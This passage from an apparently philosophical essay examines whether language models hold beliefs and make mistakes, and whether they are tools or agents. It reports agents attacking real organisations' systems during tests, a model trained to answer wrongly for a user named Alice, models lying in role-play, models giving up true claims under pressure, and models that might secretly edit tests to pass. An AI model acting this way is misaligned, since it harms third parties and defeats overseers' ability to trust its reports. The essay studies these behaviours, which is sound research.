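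They then tried to summarise all of a model's answers about a case with one number between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as its degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For example, they predicted the 13 choices from the three answers about likelihood. To test this, they checked how often the predictions ranked a pair of cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable of their nine models scored roughly between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models did much worse. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

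For the best models, the probability that the model stated had over 90% of the predictive power of the estimate from all the other answers. Predictions for these models also remained accurate in an area that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their formula, and when the choice was presented in a new way. Weaker models were more sensitive to presentation. They often needed a higher probability before acting if the choice was presented as a bet, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in that comparison, showed little of this effect.

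These results bear on Friedman and Duede's distinction, though Smolin and Wilder did not design the study to test it. If a model's estimate were mere acceptance, it should shift as missing a case becomes more serious, whereas a belief should stay the same and only how high the estimate must be before the model acts should change. One number predicted the best models' choices well even though the stakes varied, as one would expect of a belief. This evidence is limited because the stakes existed only in the prompt and the model lost nothing by choosing badly.

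The study gives interpretationism its most direct support, because ascribing degrees of belief to the best models made their choices predictable. It also shows some of the tendencies that the dispositional account requires. Smolin and Wilder did not look inside the models, so the study neither supports nor undermines the representational account. They note that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

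A sceptic might compare language models to a hospital's risk calculator that turns a patient's age and blood pressure into a score and recommends screening above a fixed level. Anyone who knew that level could calculate the score and predict the recommendation perfectly, without saying that the calculator believes anything. This objection is weaker for the strongest models, because the same method predicts what they do about patients, Werewolf players and psychology experiments, and nobody has a simple formula that would replace it.

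### Barcelona, the Moon and 2 + 2

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others. They will usually change their minds about where a friend lives if they hear that she has moved, but losing an argument won't make them stop believing that 2 + 2 = 4. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models hold any claims this firmly. They chose five: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that astronauts landed on the Moon, that evolution happened, that the Earth is not flat, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

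Each conversation began with a false statement that the model rejected, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. The researchers applied pressure without offering evidence about the claim. They appealed to friendship, questioned whether the model could know anything, exploited its earlier concessions or argued about the argument. They counted the model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement. The study compared eight models available in October 2025 with eight successors available in February 2026.

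Some models accepted that Barcelona was the capital after agreeing that friends should trust each other. In other conversations, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 first rejected the claim that the Earth was flat, then stated it outright after the researchers pointed out that the models couldn't check their scientific sources. Some newer models resisted for longer and rejected kinds of pressure that had worked on older ones, but the researchers still found ways to make models give up their original claims. The researchers concluded that these claims did not qualify as core beliefs under the conditions they tested.

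This counts against some dispositional claims about belief, since a firm believer that the Earth is round should not be so easy to talk into denying it. But finding one way to get a denial doesn't show how often a model would give one, and the study describes only selected conversations. Counting suspended judgement as giving up the claim may also exaggerate the problem. A student can leave a philosophy seminar saying that she no longer knows whether 2 + 2 = 4, then check her change at the shop just as before. Whether she still counts correctly is a better test of what she believes, and researchers could test a model the same way after it gives up the claim.

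Sokol and colleagues say their results don't show that models lack all core beliefs, or the internal representations that might go with them. Even a model with no core beliefs could have ordinary ones, like the man's belief about his friend's address. Some philosophers, following Wittgenstein, would find this hard to accept, because they think people can test ordinary beliefs only against beliefs they don't question.

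Users can also influence a model by saying what they believe. *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It* (2026) paired questions about known facts with differently worded statements of a user's belief, and tested 16 models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters. Larger models tended to follow the user's statement less than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions followed it less than models without that training. Some wordings influenced models more consistently than others. This is a problem for the view that these models have stable beliefs about such facts, since a change in the user's phrasing is not evidence about the world.

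### Answers that change with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability of this kind may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. They hold that a believer's dispositions to act must be stable enough for its goals and beliefs to explain what it does. They find some evidence of such stability in games, where models adjust their offers to other players, and in programs that write software over many steps, testing their code and changing their plans when something fails. But a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently, so they conclude that the evidence is not decisive.

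The instability objection also applies to measurements inside models. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) studied how models represent beliefs, including in tasks that require working out what somebody else believes. It found that these representations were brittle when the prompt varied, although targeted changes to the activations could correct wrong answers. If a state represents a character's false belief under only one wording of the story, it is a poor candidate for a belief about that character.

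Making models larger doesn't necessarily solve this. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) used multiple-choice questions on which every option was acceptable, so they measured whether a model's answers were consistent with each other, not whether it knew the facts. Size alone did not improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models with this training also made more logical errors. These results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that more capable models are more coherent, because capability depends on training as well as size.

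One possible reply is that some changes in a model's answers are reasonable, because a prompt can contain evidence and a believer should respond to evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats both prompts and direct changes to activations as ways of altering a model's degree of belief in underlying concepts. This may explain why a model changes its answer after reading a new document. It is less useful for explaining why an answer changes when someone only rewords the question, since rewording usually adds no information.

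The same reply helps answer the argument that models can't have beliefs because their weights stay fixed after training. The philosopher Grace Helton holds that nobody believes something unless they can change their mind in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model can adapt within a conversation, for example by accepting a correction, even though its weights don't change. It usually loses what it learned when the conversation ends, but people forget things too. Their answer seems right. The classifier that labelled the panda a gibbon couldn't adapt in this way.

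In another reply to the instability objection, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. A model that plays chess in one conversation and writes poetry in another would then be two agents, and only the first would want to win at chess.

Smolin and Wilder's study offers some support for this. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model's answers predicted its choices better when both followed the same piece of reasoning, but they usually had some predictive value even when the reasoning differed. So what looks like belief seems to come partly from the conversation and partly from the model.

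But treating one model as several believers can make the objection too easy to answer. If a man says on Monday that his brother is honest and on Tuesday that his brother is a thief, and has learned nothing in between, people don't conclude that he is two men with consistent views. The reply is plausible only if each conversation shows a stable set of beliefs, but in Sokol and colleagues' examples, models changed their answers within a single conversation.

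Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that a model may have stable beliefs but not always state them. Its answers could vary while its beliefs and goals stay the same. For example, a model that agrees that Barcelona is the capital of Spain may only be trying to please the user. But a defender of this view could explain away any inconsistency as a lie. To prevent this, researchers could take a probe that already worked on other sentences, including negated ones, and apply it before and after the model changed its answer. If the probe still marked "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" as false, and the model later used the internal state that the probe reads to plan a trip to the Spanish parliament, there would be good reason to think its belief had not changed.

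## When a language model says something false

A model can agree that Barcelona is the capital of Spain in the same words whether or not it believes it. Under premise 4 of the tool argument, a false answer is the model's mistake only if it fails by the model's own standard. To apply the premise to a particular answer, we need to know why the model gave it.

### Five explanations of one wrong answer

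Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The capital is Canberra. If the computer is working properly, there are at least five possible explanations for the wrong answer.

1. The model represents Sydney as the capital, perhaps because many people make this error in the text it learned from.
2. It represents Canberra as the capital but says "Sydney" anyway, for example to agree with the user.
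3. It has no settled answer and guesses.
4. It is playing a character, such as a quiz contestant who knows no geography.
5. It continues the text in a likely way, and no state inside it takes either answer to be true.

Only the first explanation involves a false belief about Australia, and only if the state plays the role of a belief. A quiz contestant who picks an answer at random doesn't believe it, but a wrong guess can still be a failure by her own standard, since she wants to be right. If the fifth explanation is correct, the model has no view that could be mistaken, as the tool argument claims.

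Further tests can help to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Reword the question | Penalise errors and allow "I don't know" | Remove the pressure or the role | Ask for a route to the Australian parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | A route to Sydney |
| Says what it takes to be false | Sydney, while the reason for saying it lasts | Probably still Sydney | Canberra | A route to Canberra, unless it keeps up the pretence |
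| Guess | The answer varies | "I don't know" | The answer still varies | Either city, unless it looks up the answer |
| Character | Sydney, in character | Whatever the character would say | Canberra | Sydney in character, Canberra out of it |
| Text with no stand | Whatever the new wording makes likely | Whatever usually follows such instructions | Whatever the new text makes likely | No reliable connection with the first answer |

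Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s, show the fifth explanation in its simplest form. They predict each word from only the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "She lost it and was completely out of". The model can use only the words "out of", which don't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", and the model must choose one of these endings, it will be wrong at least half the time. It has no state that could represent the person as a man, so when it writes "his mind" about a woman, it has no false belief about her.

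Large language models aren't necessarily the same just because their developers train them to predict the next word. People sometimes argue that they must be, but Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. They point out that developers usually train the models further for other purposes, and that the task that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system does. A model might predict text about capitals well by representing which city is the capital, though the fifth explanation may still be correct for a particular answer.

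### Lies, roles and changed beliefs

The explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. To test a lie detector for language models, researchers need examples that they know are deliberate deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by the Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, argues that nobody has enough of these.

In one existing test, researchers tell a model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and that nobody else knows about a recent incident. The user then plays the President and asks whether the documents are still secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. This answer would count as dishonest on the test, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they told models in such scenarios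 to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models almost always dropped the character, which supports the fourth explanation.

When the researchers told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They suggest that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did giving it an implausible or fictional identity, which suggests that it was not just following instructions. This is some evidence for a false belief, because a model has little other information about its identity, and a prompt from the people running it is usually reliable. The evidence would be stronger if Gemini also used the false identity in other tasks, for example by looking in Qwen's manual to find out what it could do.

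In a third case, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and demanded a single letter in reply. He claimed that a correct answer would help him build a biological weapon, while a wrong one would make his project fail. Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan, which a liar would have kept quiet. Smith and colleagues think the model may have been caught between refusing the request and obeying the demand for a letter, though they also allow that it may have been trying to deceive the user and done it badly.

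A model can also give a false answer out of habit. Researchers trained one model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name was Alice. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have no thoughts about what its owner believes. If it keeps whining when she is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, if we told the model that Alice already knew the right answer and it still gave her the wrong one, it would probably not be trying to make her believe anything.

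Asking the same question in several ways often reveals what a model takes to be true, but it doesn't work well on a model that is keeping up a lie. Researchers then have to rely on the model's behavior in other situations, or on a probe that has proved reliable on other statements.

### Facts that appear only once

When a language model confidently states a plausible falsehood, researchers call it a hallucination, although it has little in common with human hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

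The third explanation fits these answers best. If the model had a false belief about the date, it should have given the same wrong date each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers like these "confabulation" and takes them as a sign that the model has no stable belief. By contrast, large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which people mention often.

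Kalai and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. In the first stage of training, a model learns to match the statistics of a huge collection of text. They show that this produces false statements even if every statement in the collection is true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Anyone can turn a language model into a judge of statements by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. Suppose the judge then faces a mixture in which half the statements are true ones, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are random falsehoods. Then, apart from two corrections that are usually small:

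share of the model's output that is false ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged

The judge can make two kinds of error. If it accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects true statements, the model gives them too little probability. A well-calibrated model must then draw a matching share of its output from the statements to which it gives low probability, and nearly all of these are false. For a person's birthday, for example, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one.

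The two corrections cover cases where false statements don't outnumber true ones so heavily, or where the model is badly calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues need only a weaker form of calibration, which they argue the first stage of training tends to produce.

If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model has no pattern to work it out from, so the judge can only guess and gets about half the statements wrong. By the formula, nearly all the birthdays that the model states for such people will then be false.

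Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using a method of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, 20 of which are of species she has seen only once. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a species she has never seen. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

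As with Turing's induction machine and the Devon villagers, these errors can occur without anyone having made a mistake. They can also occur without the model having a false belief. A model that gives every date in the year the same small probability of being the birthday represents its own ignorance correctly. When it has to produce one date, the printed answer misrepresents the birthday even though nothing inside the model does.

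### How exams reward guessing

A model could answer "I don't know" instead of producing a date, so Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and answered "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Developers try to reduce hallucinations in later training, but they also compare their models on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

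They propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers. If this threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident should therefore abstain, because answering would lose it 0.6 points on average:

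0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, even a model that is only 10% confident does better by guessing. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions to show how much this can matter.

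| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher if only right answers count. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would average about −2 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini about −0.6. When the newer model answered, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Skipping questions at random would not have made its other answers more reliable, so it seems to have tended to skip the ones it would have got wrong, though other differences between the models could explain some or all of the gap.

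In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same research, Vempala (2025) says that later training destroys the calibration the first stage produced, because it treats "I don't know" as no better than an error. People chose that scoring rule, so a defender of the tool argument could fairly call these falsehoods a design fault. But teachers also set exams that reward bluffing, and a student who invents a date in one is still making her own guess. Whether the model's guess is also its own depends on whether the model was trying to be right, which we can't tell from the scoring rule.

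### Whether chatbots talk bullshit

An estate agent who tells every buyer that the street never floods, without knowing or caring whether it does, is doing what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, which is not quite the same as lying. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes his explanation that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. A bullshitter may do neither, and may even say something true, but he necessarily tries to deceive people about his "enterprise". The estate agent wants buyers to think he is telling them about the street, when he is only trying to sell a house.

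Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that "bullshit" describes chatbots' output better than "lies" or "hallucinations". In their view, the programs cannot be concerned with truth, and their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact. Humphries (2022), in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, explains that soft bullshit is anything said without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive people about what the speaker is doing. Hicks and colleagues think that chatbots produce at least the soft kind. They think the choice of word matters because descriptions of a new technology influence policymakers and the public.

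Their view supports the tool argument. If a chatbot has no regard for truth, it does not take anything to be true, so it can't be mistaken.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept is moral and does not fit a system that isn't an agent. Soft bullshit partly answers this objection, because it requires no intention to deceive. But if lacking any concern for truth is enough, a machine that prints random birthdays also produces soft bullshit. To call a machine's output bullshit is then to say little more than that the machine has no beliefs, which is the point in dispute.

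A better objection is that "without regard for the truth" can be tested, if it means that truth makes no difference to what the model says. The claim then seems false of large models' answers to simple factual questions, since researchers have changed those answers by altering the internal states that register truth. It is more plausible for Kalai's birthday, where DeepSeek-V3 produced three dates with nothing to support them. It is less plausible if a chatbot looks up a fact and changes its answer to match. So Frankfurt's word "bullshit" may well describe some of a model's answers but not the model as a whole.

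Hicks and colleagues could insist that regard for truth requires caring about it, and that no amount of accurate output shows that a machine cares. This may be right, but if belief also required caring about truth, dogs probably couldn't have beliefs.

Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program. Doing so seems useful as a warning to a student who copies references from a chatbot without checking them. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants to prevent more false answers, because she needs to know which of the five explanations is correct.

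### Noticing an error

A child who writes that 7 + 5 is 11, then counts on her fingers and changes the answer, shows that she has a standard and can apply it to her own work. Language models sometimes do something similar, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did when it changed its answer to Schwitzgebel's question from iron to cobalt.

Kalai and colleagues give an example in which writing out the steps prevents an error. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length in writing before it answers, spelled out the word, checked each letter and found one D. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which models' answers to questions and their internal activations helped predict whether a statement was accurate. So a model may contain a sign that its answer is doubtful and still state it confidently.

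A language model can change its answer without correcting a mistake. In Sokol and colleagues' conversations, models gave up true claims without being given any evidence against them. A model that apologises and changes its answer whenever a user objects hasn't detected an error. One could test for this by raising the same vague objection to a right answer and a wrong one. A model that can find its own errors should check both answers and change only the wrong one.

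Current models therefore seem to correct themselves sometimes, but not reliably. The classifier that labelled the panda a gibbon could not correct itself at all. When a model works out the right answer and replaces its wrong one, it is applying a standard to its own output.

### Comparison with human errors

Some of these errors resemble human ones. Kalai and colleagues compare a model that invents a date to a student who bluffs in an exam, and add that people learn outside school that admitting uncertainty is useful. Models also repeat popular misconceptions from their training text, much as people repeat what they have heard.

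Other errors have causes that people don't share. DeepSeek-V3 probably miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because it receives the word as the pieces D, EEP, SEE and K instead of letter by letter. OpenAI notes that large models rarely misspell words or forget to close a bracket, because spelling and brackets follow regular patterns, but they do invent arbitrary facts. Many people misspell words but are unlikely to invent a date when asked for a stranger's birthday.

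A language model and a person can make the same mistake for different reasons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may wrongly answer the question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" because it is unlike most of their training text. People get it wrong too, but usually because they think of the materials and overlook the words "a pound".

Millière and Buckner note that sceptics take a model's failures on reworded tasks as evidence that it relied on familiar patterns and never understood the task. But they warn that a failure doesn't always show that an ability is missing, because something unrelated may have interfered. For example, an accountant who knows how to add may still get a column wrong when tired.

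An error may count as a mistake even if it doesn't resemble a human one. A dog that follows an old scent to an empty burrow seems mistaken about where the rabbit is, though few people would go wrong in that way. The pattern of a system's errors is more useful as evidence of what the system responds to than as a test of whether it can make mistakes. For example, a model that miscounts letters but not words probably represents words more directly than letters.

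### Attacks on real systems during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The same month, OpenAI found that its language agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

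The attacks would be mistakes in the sense of premise 4 if the models falsely believed that the real systems were part of the exercise, but it is unclear whether they did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test would score them. An agent with that goal might attack a company's systems whether it believed they were simulated, knew they were real, or did not represent the difference at all. The word "misconfigured" does not settle the question in Anthropic's case either, because it describes how people set up the tests, not what the models believed about their situation.

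We don't need a false belief to explain why agents built to break into computers break into the ones they can reach. If a torpedo in a naval exercise follows the engine noise of the wrong ship, we don't have to suppose it believes the ship is a target. A false belief would become a better explanation if evidence about the target changed what the agents did. Suppose some agents found obviously invented customer records and carried on, while others found signs that the customers were real and stopped. The simplest explanation would be that the first group believed the target was simulated and the second believed it was real.

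In a related study of conversations, Smith and colleagues asked models whether various prompts were likely to come from real use. Larger and newer models judged most of the artificial scenarios implausible, but the researchers warn that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks. If the agents never considered whether their targets were real, they had no false belief about it, just as a driver who never thinks about the speed limit doesn't believe there is none.

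## Tools and agents

While OpenAI was using its language agents in a test, they probably attacked Hugging Face. If so, they were both tools and agents, which sounds odd because people often treat the words as opposites.

A tool is something that someone uses for their own purposes. "Tool" describes a role, as "paperweight" does, and a stone can become a paperweight or stop being one without changing in any other way. An agent is something that acts in pursuit of goals that can be attributed to it. To find out whether something is an agent, we have to look at how and why it acts, not only at how people use it.

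### Living tools

In Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd* (1874), a young sheepdog chases his master's flock over the edge of a chalk pit. Hardy suggests that the dog thought his job was to run after sheep, so the more he ran after them, the better.

The farmer kept the dog as a tool for moving sheep, but the dog also had a goal and, if Hardy is right, a false belief about its job. A dog can also make mistakes that are not its owner's. If a farmer gives the wrong whistle and the dog drives the sheep into the wrong field, the farmer has made the mistake, but a dog that searches behind a wall for a sheep that has already left has made its own.

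Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that a ship's helmsman has a lifeless tool in the rudder and a living one in the lookout. The helmsman can use the lookout even though the lookout has beliefs. Those beliefs make him useful, since his job is to notice rocks and judge how far away they are. Employers use their employees in a similar way.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called a slave a living tool and a tool a lifeless slave. He added that a master can't be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being. Aristotle was wrong to defend slavery, but even he didn't conclude that being used as tools meant slaves had no beliefs.

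Being a tool does not rule out having beliefs. Nor can a thing's role settle whether it has them. If a shepherd retires and keeps her dog as a pet, the dog stops being a tool but doesn't gain any beliefs as a result.

People who say that a computer is *only* a tool usually mean that it serves other people's goals and has none of its own. This is a stronger claim than that people use computers, and it would be a better reason to deny that computers have beliefs, since a belief helps guide what its holder does. But it doesn't follow from the fact that people use computers. To establish it, we need to know what makes a goal a thing's own.

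### What an image classifier lacks

Butlin's answer begins with the idea that an agent's activity can go well or badly. No such standard applies to a glacier's movement. A heart has a function but is not an agent, so something can have a function without having a goal. Butlin thinks this is also true of AlexNet, the picture classifier. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, so his theory implies that its labels are actions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

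Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. DQN receives the score and the pixels on the screen, and chooses among the moves a player could make with a joystick. It had to learn each game separately, and lost its ability to play one game when it was trained on another.

AlexNet's developers used supervised learning. After each picture, the network received the correct label, and its own answer made no difference to which picture came next. DQN's developers used reinforcement learning, in which nobody supplies the right move. The only feedback DQN received was the change in the score, and its moves affected what appeared on the screen next. To play well, it had to learn to make moves that earned no points themselves but led to situations in which it could score.

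Butlin concludes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means that information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence it, and it must work to increase some form of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

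### How an unrewarded step gains value

Suppose a game has two steps. The player picks up a key, which earns nothing, and then opens a door, which earns 10 points and ends the game. DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every action, the method calculates how far the old estimate differs from a new one:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

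Here R is the reward the system just received, and Q(s, a) is its old estimate for taking action a in situation s. Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The method multiplies the result by the step size and adds the product to the old estimate.

Let γ be 0.9 and the step size 0.5, and let every estimate start at 0. The first time the system picks up the key, it receives nothing and expects nothing to follow, so the estimate for the key stays at 0. Then it opens the door:

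10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10

Half of 10 is 5, so the estimate for the door rises to 5. On the second pass, picking up the key still earns nothing, but it leads to a situation in which the best action now has an estimate of 5:

0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5

Half of 4.5 is 2.25, which becomes the new estimate for the key.

| Pass | Estimate for the key | Estimate for the door |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
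| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After many passes | Close to 9 | Close to 10 |

Suppose there is a coin next to the key, and that taking the coin earns 2 points and ends the game. The estimate for the coin can't rise above 2, so after two passes through the door, the system will favour the key, even though the coin earns points immediately and the key itself never earns any. The key is valuable only because of what it leads to, so picking it up is a means to an end. Butlin attributes the goal to the whole system, because that is what interacts with the game over a series of moves.

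AlexNet could not learn anything like this. Even if an easy picture always followed the label "panda", the network would not learn to output "panda" to get one, because its training compares each label it outputs only with the correct label for the same picture.

### Goals without beliefs

The system in this example need not believe that the key opens the door. Q-learning stores an estimate for picking up the key but no record of what happens next. Suppose the estimates have settled at 9 for the key, 10 for the door and 2 for the coin, and the designers then stop awarding points for the door. With the same step size and discount factor, the system will pick up the key and open the worthless door five more times before its estimate for the key falls below 2. Similarly, a man might keep walking to his old office out of habit after his company moves.

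Butlin also discusses R-Max, a method that keeps one table of the situations that follow each action and another of the expected rewards. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and chooses the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. If such a system corrected its table after one failure, it could take the coin on its next attempt. Its entry for the door is much closer to a belief, because it can be true or false and combines with other entries to guide a choice.

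Butlin counts both kinds of system as agents, and having a goal doesn't seem to require a record of how the world works. If so, a machine can be an agent while having, at most, beliefs about how good its actions are.

### Slot machines and copies

Butlin denies that a program is an agent if it only learns which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. This is hard to accept, since the program tries the machines, finds out what they pay and comes to favour the best one. It is unclear why having a goal should require at least two steps.

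Butlin also considers a network that learns to copy an agent. Suppose engineers record the move that DQN makes on each screen and use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. The second network will also pick up the key before it opens the door. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training took no account of what picking up the key leads to.

If both systems keep learning and the designers stop awarding points for the door, DQN will eventually stop picking up the key, but the copy will keep picking it up until somebody provides new examples.

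However, engineers often stop training a system before people use it. Butlin thinks DQN would still be an agent after its training stopped, because its past learning would still explain its moves. But if the copy were perfect, it would respond to every screen as DQN does and differ only in its history. Schwitzgebel holds that history doesn't matter in itself to what someone believes. If the same is true of goals, the copy has whatever goals DQN has. Butlin's theory is more convincing as an explanation of how a machine can acquire a goal of its own than as a test that every agent must pass.

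### Prediction and reward in language models

On Butlin's view, a language model that has learned only to predict text is not an agent. During this training, the next word is already in the text, so the model's predictions never affect its later inputs. When people use the model, each word it writes becomes part of the text it has to continue. Choosing words for their later effects could then be useful, but the model has not been trained to do so.

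Further training makes the question harder. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained with reinforcement learning to give more useful answers, but he gives no verdict on it. His test seems to give different results depending on what counts as an output. If each word counts, the early words affect what the model can write later, and a reward for the finished answer resembles the points for the door. If the whole answer counts as one output, the model is more like the program with the slot machines, because it gives an answer, receives a reward and moves on to an unrelated question.

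Butlin's test gives a clearer result for a model that learns to repair software over many steps. Suppose the model receives a reward only if the program works at the end. Running the broken program brings no reward, but it produces an error message that helps the model find the fault. If training makes the model run the program first for that reason, the model is an agent by this test.

The model's goal is less clear. If its developers judge the repair by automatic tests, the goal could be working software or passing the tests. Whether the model edited the tests when it could do so secretly would show which it was, much as a red bead can help show what a bird's inner state represents.

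### Software that only shows a plan

In discussions of AI safety, "tool" and "agent" often mark a different distinction. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew it in an essay on the Singularity Institute, a research group that feared a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be catastrophic. Karnofsky (2012) complained that the group had ignored a safer possibility, software that works like Google Maps.

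As he described it, Google Maps scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. He imagined two programs that both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could choose the tool version of almost any modern software, and that saying a tool wants something was "a category error".

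Karnofsky's distinction has little to do with belief. A programmer could turn the route-planning tool into an agent by making it drive the route instead of displaying it, without changing how it represents the roads. If the tool had no beliefs about the roads, it is hard to see how steering would give it any. Something that only advises can also have beliefs. For example, a passenger who gives directions may know the route better than the driver.

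The different senses of the words can come apart, as these examples show.

| | Do people use it for their purposes? | Has it learned to pursue a goal, in Butlin's sense? | Does it carry out its plans, as Karnofsky's agents do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheepdog | Yes | Presumably | Yes |
| Route planner that displays a map | Yes | No | No |
| Robot with a hand-written program for crossing a maze | Yes | No | Yes |
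| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model that learned to repair software by reward but now only suggests changes | Yes | Probably | No |

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that showing someone a plan is also an action. He argues that a program can explain a plan well only if it predicts how the explanation will change what the user believes. In an example he adapts from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program tells him that he will soon die whatever he does, and he kills himself. His death gets rid of the disease at no cost, although the program only displayed text.

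This objection is strong if a program chooses its words by predicting how people will react. It doesn't apply to a route planner that always draws a blue line along the best route, so it matters more for programs that can use any wording in their explanations.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the plans of a very capable program. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. He disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally makes suggestions. A car changes its fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders too quickly for anyone to approve them.

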